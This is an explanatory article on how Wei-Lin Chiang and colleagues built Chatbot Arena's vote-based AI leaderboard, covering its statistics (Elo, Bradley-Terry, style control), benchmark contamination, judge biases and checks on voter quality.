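# Wei-Lin Chiang's case for ranking chatbots by anonymous user votes

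## Why Chiang chose user votes over fixed tests

Wei-Lin Chiang is a computer scientist and a co-founder of Arena, a company that ranks AI chatbots by user votes. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor to its website types any question, two unnamed chatbots answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals which chatbot wrote which. The usual alternative is a static benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, most often with answers known in advance so that a program can mark the responses. Chiang argues that static benchmarks miss much of what people use chatbots for, and that users' votes capture it. He made most of this argument with others, starting as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley. The argument does not rule out fixed tests, some of which he helped write.

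### From Vicuna to the Arena

Chiang was studying computing systems but changed direction after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to Quinn's *In The Arena*, a profile written for Felicis, one of the company's investors. Chiang and fellow students built a chatbot called Vicuna. They started with LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released without training it for conversation, and trained it further on about 70,000 chats that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost about $300. The group released Vicuna on 30 March 2023 and then had to say how good it was.

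The students first tried using GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's newest model, as the judge. LMSYS, the research collective behind the project, described the method in its release post, *Vicuna* (2023). GPT-4 wrote the questions, the students kept 80 of them, and GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answers next to a rival's and marked each out of ten. Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's. The students called the exercise "fun and non-scientific", and the scores were indeed unreliable. Vicuna's total over the 80 questions ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 read alongside its own.

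Chiang described the difficulty in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *In the Arena*: "How do we even argue this model we trained is better than others?" There was also some rivalry with Stanford, which had a similar chatbot, Alpaca. Chiang told Quinn, laughing, that "we wanted to prove that ours is better".

The group already ran a demo site for its model Vicuna. They added other models, then a side-by-side view because visitors wanted to compare them, and then they hid the names and asked people to vote. "So the community decides which one is better, not us," Chiang told Latent Space. Hiding the names mattered because the group was ranking its own model against others. Voting began in late April 2023, and on 3 May Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), with Chiang as third author, announced the platform and its first 4,700 votes in *Chatbot Arena*. Vicuna ranked first among nine openly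 available models, but it fell behind once commercial models were added. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed GPT-4 at 1227 and the same Vicuna model at 1061 on the Elo scale, a chess-style rating in which the difference between two scores predicts who wins.

The project moved to its own site under the name LMArena in September 2024, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). It became a company in April 2025, with Chiang as chief technology officer. It took its present name, Arena, in January 2026, and TechCrunch (2026) reported its valuation as $1.7 billion that March.

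### The argument for votes

A host of the Latent Space podcast asked Chiang why he didn't just put together a new set of test questions, which sounded much easier than building a website and waiting for people to vote. Chiang began with requests that have no answer key. If you ask a model to write an email, he said, "there's no ground truth. How do you score them?" A program can mark a multiple-choice question or run a piece of code to see whether it works, but it can't score a story that way. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the statistician who co-founded the company with Chiang, added that a team could build fifty benchmarks for fifty separate abilities and learn something real from each, but he still saw no way to fit everything these models do into a fixed test.

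User ratings and exam scores sometimes differed sharply on the early leaderboard, where LMSYS printed the ratings next to scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. LLaMA-13B and a smaller Vicuna model had nearly the same MMLU scores, 47.0 and 47.1, but users rated Vicuna at 1008 and LLaMA at 826, a gap that predicts Vicuna would win roughly three in four battles between them. Databricks' Dolly also rated above LLaMA, although it scored 25.7 on MMLU, about what guessing earns on four-option questions.

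*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that helps explain the gap. The researchers gave LLaMA and Vicuna an MMLU question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, and both answered correctly that the money supply would grow. When asked to explain how this affects daily life, with three examples, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explained interest rates, inflation and jobs. The comparison is lopsided because LLaMA had not been trained for conversation, but it shows that the exam did not measure the training that made Vicuna usable. The exam still measured knowledge, which is worth measuring alongside the ability to explain an answer.

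Chiang asks voters to compare two answers because he thinks people struggle to give an absolute rating and find it easier to say which answer they prefer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, add that, in practice, nobody could get some 90,000 users to apply the same marking scheme. Voters who would give the same answer different scores can still pick the better of two.

Angelopoulos pointed out in the podcast that head-to-head comparison has no maximum score, so it can still distinguish the best models when they approach full marks on a fixed test. Before OpenAI's o1 model arrived in 2024, several models sat at about the same level on the leaderboard, and people had begun to suspect that it was saturated. o1 then opened a clear gap. However, a win doesn't measure absolute quality. If both answers are bad, the better one still gets the vote unless the voter presses a button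 that rejects both.

Static benchmarks are also prone to contamination, which happens when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. The questions are on the internet, where training data comes from. Developers try to filter them out, typically by searching for long runs of matching text. Yang, Chiang and colleagues tested how well that works in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). They had a strong language model reword each test question, and tried again if a text-matching filter caught the new version. Then they trained small models on the reworded questions. Llama-2-13B's score rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU, about level with GPT-4, and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

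Those jumps show what an undetected leak could do in the worst case, not how much leaks have raised published scores. Training covered the reworded MMLU questions sixteen times, which no honest developer would do. Yang and colleagues' more worrying finding was that 8–18% of HumanEval, a popular programming test, overlapped with two large public collections used for training. They also found reworded HumanEval problems in a dataset generated by an OpenAI model, where presumably nobody had intended to cheat. They recommended fresh, one-time exams.

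Chiang's last argument is that user votes are closer to real use. Chiang told Business Insider in *The battle of the LLMs* (2025) that "Traditional benchmarks didn't tell us much, so we launched this project," and that new benchmarks should be "grounded in real-world use cases". If people bring their own questions, nobody has to guess what people ask. This is the weakest part of the case because it depends on who is asking, and Chiang and colleagues concede that a public chat site may not resemble use inside companies or specialist fields. The remark to Business Insider is also stronger than the position in a 2023 paper Chiang co-wrote, in which Zheng and colleagues recommended evaluating models with both kinds of benchmark.

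### Two questions about any benchmark

Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks into four types, using two distinctions. The first is whether a benchmark uses a fixed set of test items or keeps receiving new ones, which makes it a live benchmark. The second is whether the score depends on known answers or on human preference, either collected from people or approximated.

| | Known answers | Human preference |
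|---|---|---|
| **Static questions** | MMLU: the same multiple-choice questions each time, with an answer key | MT-Bench: 80 fixed open-ended questions, with a language model standing in for human judges |
| **Live questions** | Codeforces: new programming contests every week, with tests that check each solution | The Arena: users' own questions and users' votes |

The table shows which argument supports each choice. Contamination is a reason to move down a row, but a programming contest with new problems addresses it without using human preferences. The missing answer key is a reason to move across a column, but MT-Bench does that with a fixed set of questions. Choosing the bottom-right cell requires accepting both arguments. Chiang and colleagues credit DynaBench, a 2021 project, with proposing a live benchmark with people in the loop for older language tasks, and present theirs as a similar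 idea for chatbots at a much larger scale.

Collecting votes is one thing and getting a ranking out of them is another. The launch post by Zheng, Sheng and colleagues set three requirements for a system built on pairwise comparisons:

- **Scalability.** It should cope with many models even when there are too few votes to cover every pair. Nine models make 36 pairs, but fifty make 1,225.
- **Incrementality.** It should place a new model after a relatively small number of trials, without rerunning the whole tournament.
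- **Unique order.** For any two models, it should say which ranks higher or that they tie.

Chiang and his colleagues found that the existing options fell short of this standard. HELM, an academic test suite, reports many metrics but does not compare models in pairs. OpenAI's evals project collected questions but did not rank all the participating models, and the group's own GPT-4 procedure for Vicuna could not add models one at a time. Elo ratings looked promising because they give each model a single number, so a new model can be ranked after comparisons with a few models whose ratings are already known.

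The requirement for a unique order has held up least well, because a single list cannot show that one model is better at code and another at poetry. Chiang told Latent Space in 2024 that models behave very differently across domains, and by then the team had added separate leaderboards for areas such as coding and mathematics.

### Fixed tests for people building models

Chiang and colleagues note that static benchmarks dominate partly because they are cheap and reproducible. User votes lack both advantages. Clémentine Fourrier of the AI company Hugging Face had complained on an earlier episode of Latent Space that arena results aren't reproducible, because the same person might judge the same two answers differently on another day, or put harder questions to stronger models. In his own interview, Chiang volunteered another weakness: "If no one comes to vote tomorrow, then no leaderboard."

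Speed may be the more serious constraint for developers. In early 2024 the Arena received 1,000–2,000 votes a day and had about 8,000 per model. To reach that number, a new model would have needed to appear in every battle for four to eight days, and a team training a model may want to compare several versions in a week. Chiang accepts this constraint. He said developers "need static benchmark to track where they are", and his group built two for that purpose.

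MT-Bench came out in June 2023. The group sorted Arena users' questions into eight categories, including writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and wrote ten two-part questions for each. In one, the chatbot must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 serves as the LLM judge, a language model that assesses answers in place of a person. It either picks the better of two answers or, for the leaderboard, scores each answer out of ten.

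Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time on the opening questions, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, these rates drop to 66% and 63%, so GPT-4 still does about as well as a person, but people agree with each other less than 81% of the time once ties count. Agreement ranged from around 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a developer comparing two versions of the same model would be near the low end.

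The paper also reports other faults in the judge. When GPT-4 compared two near-identical answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, so the group counts a win only if it holds in both orders. GPT-4 wrongly favoured answers padded by restating their own lists in 8.7% of cases, while the other two judges did so in 91.3%. In a small test on mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own solution to refer to. MT-Bench's 80 questions are also fixed and public, which leaves them as open to contamination as any other public questions.

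Arena-Hard partly fixes that by drawing its questions from the Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user prompts and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English. They grouped the rest into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. After discarding low scorers, they took two prompts from each of 250 topics, for a total of 500. To test a model, an LLM judge first writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the model's answer with an older GPT-4's, in both orders. A run costs about $20. Repeating the filtering on a new batch of 200,000 prompts costs about $500, so the questions can change often. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a science exam written by experts, cost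 over $120,000 to create for a similar number of questions.

Arena-Hard separates models much better than MT-Bench does. Li and colleagues counted how many pairs among 20 models each test could separate with non-overlapping confidence intervals, the ranges of scores compatible with the data. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs, Arena-Hard 87.4% and the Arena itself 85.8%. The paper's best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, comes from a comparison with the Arena's harder English prompts, after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting on both sides. The correlation with the ordinary English leaderboard was lower, at 93.2%.

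Arena-Hard leaves out conversations of more than one turn and anything outside English. Its judge also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than users did and Anthropic's lower, a bias that adding a second judge from Google reduced. The filter removes vague and trivial prompts, including "hi" and a cluster about flirty texting, because they don't separate strong models from weak ones. But people do type such prompts, and one reason for collecting votes was to reflect what people type. Arena-Hard also can't replace the Arena indefinitely, because Li and colleagues judge it by how well it reproduces the ranking that more than a million votes had already established. Detecting a later shift in users' preferences would require new votes.

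## How votes are collected and turned into a ranking

Every Arena score is calculated from battles, and the basic rules of a battle have changed little since 2023. Chiang and colleagues left the prompt box empty to get varied questions, and they hid the models' names, which stops voters from favouring a company they already like. A visitor who can't choose after the first answers can keep talking to both models.

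Visitors end the battle by clicking one of four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". The last two let undecided visitors avoid guessing, since a guess would be recorded as a real preference. Visitors could keep chatting after the vote revealed the models' names, but for the launch ranking Zheng, Sheng and colleagues counted only votes cast while the names were hidden.

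Voters can get around the anonymity by asking a model who made it. The team first used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing names such as "Claude" or "OpenAI". According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added a language model in July 2025 that looks for users trying to identify a model, for instance by asking its name. The company discards the votes it flags, which make up fewer than 4% of the total. In the same update, the company capped how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes and keeps a few popular prompts from dominating the scores.

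Some votes come from the middle of a conversation. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session produced 118 votes. All of these votes count. Since May 2026 the rankings have also included votes from people who had not asked for a battle. In 10% of the sessions where someone is chatting with a single model, Arena turns the chat into a battle between two randomly chosen models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both biases with the technique it uses for style, described below.

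### Elo ratings

The first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which the chess world has used for over 60 years. One formula predicts the result of a battle from the two models' ratings, A and B:

chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Vicuna led the launch table with 1169 points, followed by Koala, another Berkeley chatbot, with 1082. The 87-point gap predicts that Vicuna wins about 62% of their battles. A 400-point gap would predict a 91% win rate.

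A second formula updates each rating after a battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and K scales the rating change. Suppose K is 32. If Vicuna beats Koala, Vicuna gains 32 × (1 − 0.62), or about 12 points, and Koala loses the same amount. If Koala wins, it gains about 20 points and Vicuna loses 20, because that result was more surprising.

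The order of the votes affects the ratings because later votes count for more. If Vicuna beats Koala and then loses to it, Vicuna finishes on 1160, but if it loses first and then wins, it finishes on 1163. Counting recent results more makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes over the years, but a chatbot with fixed weights does not change between battles.

The team noticed early on that the ratings moved around too much. A smaller K steadies them, but new models then take longer to reach their proper place. As a stopgap, the team shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculated Elo ratings for each. This steadied the scores but made the confidence intervals too wide, according to LMSYS's December 2023 announcement of a change of method.

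### The Bradley-Terry model

The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each chatbot one strength and fits all the strengths to all the votes at once. If two chatbots have strengths a and b, then:

chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

This is the Elo prediction curve in different units, and multiplying a strength by about 174 puts it on the Elo scale. Elo adjusts ratings after each battle, but here a computer searches for the set of strengths that makes the whole record of votes most probable. If there are only two models and one wins 62 of 100 battles, the best-fitting gap is ln(62/38), or 0.49, which is 85 points on the Elo scale. With hundreds of models, each strength has to fit all of that model's results, and two models that have never met can be compared through shared opponents. This lets the Arena rank many models without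 testing every pair, which is one of the launch post's three requirements. The order of the votes no longer matters, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The new scores were very close to the old ones. The main improvement was that the confidence intervals now reflected how many votes each model had.

Bradley-Terry assumes that a model stays the same, but a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling votes for different versions of GPT-4, and found that the March 2023 version rated 1201 and the June version 1152. Users may have preferred the March version, or the voters or their questions might have changed after it left the Arena in June, before it could face the newer models. The team put it back online to check, and it still performed well across 1,000 new votes.

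A deeper assumption is that one number per model is enough. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, Bradley-Terry would give the three models equal scores and wrongly predict even odds for every pair. A single score also hides how voters disagree. If A wins 60% of its battles with B, that could mean every voter slightly prefers A, or that 60% of voters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, B is the better choice for 40% of voters.

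Chiang and colleagues don't claim that the formula is exactly true. They use an error estimate, called a sandwich estimate, that remains valid in large samples even when the formula is not exactly true. In that case, the resulting interval describes the best single score for a model across its opponents, but that score can still mispredict how the model does against a particular opponent. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of four ranking methods by researchers at the university, who found that the same votes could produce different results depending on the method and how it was implemented.

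### Confidence intervals and tied ranks

A model's score would be slightly different if another few thousand people had voted. The Arena long estimated this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which involves drawing votes at random from the record, allowing repeats, and refitting the scores many times to see how much they vary. In July 2025 the company switched to a formula that gives nearly the same confidence intervals with far less computing. It also improved its weighting scheme so that battles between frequently paired models count for less, which keeps models with a long history from dominating. The new weighting made the intervals wider and produced more ties.

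In the 2024 paper, a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Since November 2025, Arena has given every model a unique rank based on its score and has shown ties through a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks consistent with the intervals. The best rank is the one a model would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom, and the worst rank is calculated the opposite way.

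Angelopoulos told Latent Space in 2024 that the confidence intervals were not adjusted for the number of models compared. At the usual 95% level, about one interval in twenty misses the true score even when every assumption holds, or around 21 on a list of 427 models. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about the whole ranking requires wider intervals, and their paper shows both the wider and the unadjusted intervals.

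### Choosing which models to pair

If one model nearly always beats another, one more vote between them adds little information, while the result for a close or rarely tested pair is still uncertain. Chiang and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that picks each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink that pair's confidence interval. They tested the rule in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes.

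The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a set precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. It needed 16,400 votes instead of 17,200 to do the same for the scores, only about 5% fewer. The gain is probably smaller because a win rate depends on votes for one pair, while a score uses all of a model's battles, so the choice of the next opponent matters less. The rule therefore helps only slightly with the ranking, whose precision still depends mostly on the number of votes.

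### Separating style from substance

In summer 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes. They dealt with this by adding style to the Bradley-Terry calculation:

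chance that the first model wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g·z)))

Here z lists the style differences between the two answers (in length, headers, bold text and lists), and g is the weight of each difference, estimated from the votes. The length difference is divided by the combined length of the two answers, because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) matter much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The computer fits the strengths and the style weights together. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the length weight accounts for that advantage and the model's own score no longer includes it.

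Length mattered much more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

The effect is still visible in two Arena tables from autumn 2026. Without style control, GPT-4o mini clearly leads Claude 3 Opus, 1286 points to 1262. With style control, Claude 3 Opus has 1322 points and GPT-4o mini has 1318, close enough to count as a tie. The tables are about three weeks apart, but neither model gained votes in between, so nearly all of this 28-point swing comes from style control.

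Style control assumes that nothing but their length explains why longer answers win, which can't be confirmed from the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a model working through the steps of a reasoning question, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The adjustment may then discount part of a real improvement as padding. The formula also gives length the same weight for every model and every kind of question, although a user asking for a one-line command presumably wants a shorter answer than one asking for an essay. The three researchers proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of style directly.

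Style control was at first an optional view. A host of Latent Space said he had expected it to become the default. Angelopoulos was reluctant because that would introduce the team's own opinion, and he suggested polling the community. The host replied that having no opinion is also an opinion, and the transcript attributes the next line to Chiang, "There's no neutral choice here." That seems right, because choosing between the plain and adjusted rankings means deciding whether the appeal of a long answer is part of a model's quality.

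Arena has since made style control the default for text. After noticing that style affects votes differently in search, it switched its search leaderboard back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 while it studied why.

Chiang co-wrote a follow-up in April 2025, Arena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emoji and tone to the list of style differences. A Google model sorted each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be insulted ("Roast me") and enjoy the result. Controlling for tone, emoji and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the drier Claude 3.7. This adjustment has the same weakness as the original method, since a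 friendly answer may also be a better one.

### How to read a current table

These are the top four text models in mid-November 2026, from Arena's table with style control:

| Model | Arena score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

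With a four-point lead over Argon, Carbon is expected to win 50.6% of their battles, counting a tie as half a win. The table controls for style, so this prediction applies to answers of similar length and formatting, and users' actual votes may split differently. By 22 November the lead had grown to seven points (Arena, 2026), which raises the expected win rate to only 51%.

The order of the top two could easily change. When models are about evenly matched, turning one of Carbon's 4,273 votes from a win into a loss lowers its score by about a sixth of a point. About 25 such reversals, or 0.6% of its votes, would erase its four-point lead over Argon. Argon has more votes, so moving its score by four points would take about 120 reversals. These rough estimates ignore ties and weighting, but the same arithmetic gives margins of error of about 10 points for Carbon and 5 for Argon, which match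 the published ones.

Margins shrink slowly, because halving one takes about four times as many votes. The intervals of two models four points apart would stop overlapping only if each margin fell below two points. Models in this table with margins as small as two points have more than 120,000 votes each. A new model rarely gets that many before a newer one replaces it at the top.

However, one model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Muse Wonder is 15 points behind Carbon, but its rank spread includes first place. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between the scores is about 12 points, so a direct comparison would put Carbon ahead. The rank spread is more cautious because it allows for one model being at the bottom of its range while the other is at the top, which is unlikely.

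Scores also depend on the settings, so numbers from different tables aren't directly comparable. Leaving out ties removes roughly a quarter of the votes. Carbon's score then rises to 1550 and Argon's to 1547, and their margins widen to 13 and 7, even though neither model has improved. LMArena has released the code behind its leaderboards as *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can try other settings on the vote data it publishes.

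For someone choosing a chatbot, the gap in points between models is more useful than their ranks. The tenth model in the mid-November table has 1497 points, so it should win about 46% of its battles with Carbon. The fiftieth has 1471 and should still win about 42%.

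## Checking the votes, the voters and their tasks

The published margins of error assume that new votes would come from the same kinds of voters asking the same kinds of questions. They don't account for the possibility that voters miss mistakes or ask different questions from most chatbot users. In early 2024, when the Arena had about 240,000 votes, Chiang and colleagues checked the prompts, the votes and the voters. The models they used are long outdated, but they found weaknesses that the company was still working on in 2026.

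### What people ask

To see how varied the prompts were, the researchers used software to group prompts with similar meanings, then had GPT-4-Turbo name each group's topic from ten of its prompts. They found about 600 topics, including poetry, mathematics and medical questions, and the largest made up only about 1% of prompts.

That shows variety, but varied prompts can still differ from ordinary use. Basic Python, Python games, SQL databases and C++ each counted as a separate topic, so a site used mainly by programmers could also produce hundreds of small topics.

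The mix matters because a model's lead depends on the topic. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge instead of voters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on game programming, 73.3% on SQL and 53.3% on film recommendations. One of the film prompts asked which of two films came out first, and both models got it right.

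If ties are ignored, those win rates put GPT-4 ahead by about 587 Elo points on games and 23 on films. Both numbers are rough because thirty prompts is a small sample, but the difference between them is much too large to be luck. If visitors asked only these two kinds of question, in equal numbers, GPT-4 would win 75% of battles and lead by 191 points. If one prompt in ten were about games and the rest about films, it would win 58% and lead by 54.

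The languages were less varied than the topics. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, but 77% were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language was below 2%. The overall ranking therefore mostly reflected answers in English, and being unusually good in Russian would have done little to raise a model's position.

### Whether voters choose the better answer

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked experts to rejudge 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. They probably differed from ordinary voters more in the time they took than in specialist knowledge.

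| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues say the crowd and the experts agree at a high rate. They attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, and most of the crowd's additional disagreement to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

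However, high agreement is easy to reach when one model wins most of the time. Ignoring ties, two people who picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as the crowd and expert 1 did, but otherwise chose at random, would agree on about 75% of the Llama battles, slightly more than the 72.8% in the table. That result is poor evidence that the crowd and the expert were responding to the same things in the answers. The GPT-3.5 battles are better evidence, since the crowd agreed with the two experts 73.8% and 83.1% of the time, compared with about 67% and 71% expected by chance.

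For a ranking, the win rates matter more than agreement on each battle. The crowd's votes gave GPT-4-Turbo a win rate of 81.2% against Llama, which corresponds to a gap of about 254 Elo points. Expert 1's votes gave it 89.4%, or about 370 points. Both experts put GPT-4-Turbo further ahead of both opponents than the crowd did.

Careless voting could explain this. If a fifth of voters had clicked at random and the rest had voted like expert 1, GPT-4-Turbo would have won about 81% of the Llama battles. Random votes move every pair's win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between scores but doesn't change the ranking. Missed factual errors are more serious because they help whichever model makes more of them, and collecting more votes doesn't remove that advantage.

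Voters are at least fairly consistent about which answer they prefer, but they have become more likely to call both answers bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

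But when voters did choose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This supports Chiang's decision to ask for comparisons. If the Arena had asked for marks out of ten, an unchanged model would probably have seemed to get worse. The vote records didn't include the chatbots' answers, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check whether the preferred answers were correct.

Arena began ranking models partly on correctness in July 2026. The company labelled more than two million factual claims from about 170,000 text and search battles, and combined the labels with the votes in one Bradley-Terry calculation. Correctness has a default weight of 25%. The company says this keeps both inaccurate models and truthful models that people find unhelpful from reaching the top.

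This adjustment directly addresses confident errors, but visitors have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). In the default ranking, a false statement doesn't lower a model's score if the voter doesn't notice it. The adjustment also counts a claim as true only if credible online sources support it, so it does little to catch subtle bugs in code.

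There is less evidence on flattery. In its study of sentiment, Arena tested whether an emotional tone improves a model's ranking. Agreeing with a user who is wrong is a more harmful kind of flattery, and testing for it would require battles in which the user is mistaken and only one of the models points it out.

### Catching abnormal voters

Chiang and colleagues also tried to identify people whose votes add only noise, such as someone who types "hi" a hundred times. Their detector compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. Suppose one earlier voter in twenty chose the second model of a pair. A new vote for that model then gets a value of about 0.05, because so few people had voted that way. The detector combines a user's values, p, into one total:

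total = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ...)

Unusual votes raise the total quickly, and the detector flags the user if the total passes a threshold that grows with the number of votes. At the stricter of two settings, a single vote with a value of 0.05 gives a total of 6.0, below the threshold of 7.8. A second such vote in a row brings the total to 12.0, just above the threshold, which has by then risen to 11.7. The detector checks at five random points in a user's first hundred votes, so users can't predict the checks and behave well only for them.

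The researchers tested the detector on 25 users they had picked out by hand as abnormal and 25 who looked normal. At the stricter setting it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal ones.

Chiang and his co-authors describe this as a true positive rate of 90%, which is misleading. Of the 14 users flagged, 13 (93%) were abnormal, but "true positive rate" normally means the share of abnormal users caught, which was 13 out of 25, or 52%. Their "true negative rate" of 60–70% has the same problem. It matches the share of unflagged users who were normal, 24 out of 36 (67%), but the term normally means the share of normal users correctly cleared, which was 24 out of 25, or 96%.

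Even the 93% would probably be lower on the live site, because half the users in the test were abnormal. If only 50 of 1,000 users were abnormal, the detector would, at the same rates, catch 26 of them but also flag 38 normal users, so most of the people it flagged would be normal. One false alarm among 25 normal users is too little data to estimate that rate precisely, but the example shows why the company couldn't safely discard votes on this evidence alone.

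Chiang and colleagues found that the users their detector missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. The detector also ignores what people type, so someone who enters gibberish but votes much like everyone else can go undetected. The researchers called the detector a first step and said they wanted a more rigorous version.

### Who votes

According to the 2024 paper, voters were probably mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. Chiang told Latent Space that year that the people who took part in battles were "early adopters of this technology". He also said that many developers came with coding questions, and put the share at 20–30%.

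In the same interview, Angelopoulos accepted that the voters don't reflect the general population and said the Arena doesn't claim to represent the world: "We represent the people that come and vote." He thought that might be all right, since these are the power users who care most about the technology.

Angelopoulos's claim is easy to defend, but it is weaker than the claim that votes reflect real use. A hospital choosing a chatbot needs to know how doctors would judge it, and power users' opinions may be a poor guide to that. Chiang seems to see the problem. He told Business Insider in September 2025 that "we started from the tech community" and that he wanted benchmarks driven by professional experts. When asked whether models struggle in fields such as law, medicine or education, he said the team still wanted to find out what percentage of queries came from industries such as law and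 finance.

The Arena's audience has since grown from over 3 million monthly users to more than 10 million by Arena's count in June 2026. A larger audience is probably broader, but extra votes only give a more precise measure of the preferences of the people who vote.

Scale AI, which sells training data and runs a competing leaderboard, has evidence that chatbot use and model preferences vary by profession. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from Scale's users, whom they sorted into 12 professions using the job titles on their résumés. Scientists and engineers mainly used chatbots to solve problems, while lawyers relied on them heavily for drafting.

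Scale has a commercial reason to stress this. Its leaderboard can rank models by region, profession and age group, and when it launched, Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) noted that other platforms draw mostly tech enthusiasts. Scale's contributors are volunteers too, attracted by free access to expensive models, so it has its own selection problem. But because Scale records people's jobs, it can show how preferences differ between professions, which a single overall ranking can't.

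### Leaderboards for topics and experts

Chiang's team addressed the problem of mixed tasks by splitting the votes into categories. Chiang told Latent Space that users also asked what would happen if the team filtered out low-quality prompts. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an early attempt to do this. A Llama model labelled more than a million prompts for qualities such as complexity and the need for domain knowledge, but users' votes still decided the ranking.

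In November 2025 the company went further with Arena Expert, a leaderboard that includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking for 139 models that December, using style control. Two models that looked almost equal in general use turned out to be far apart:

| | General score | Expert score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
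| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

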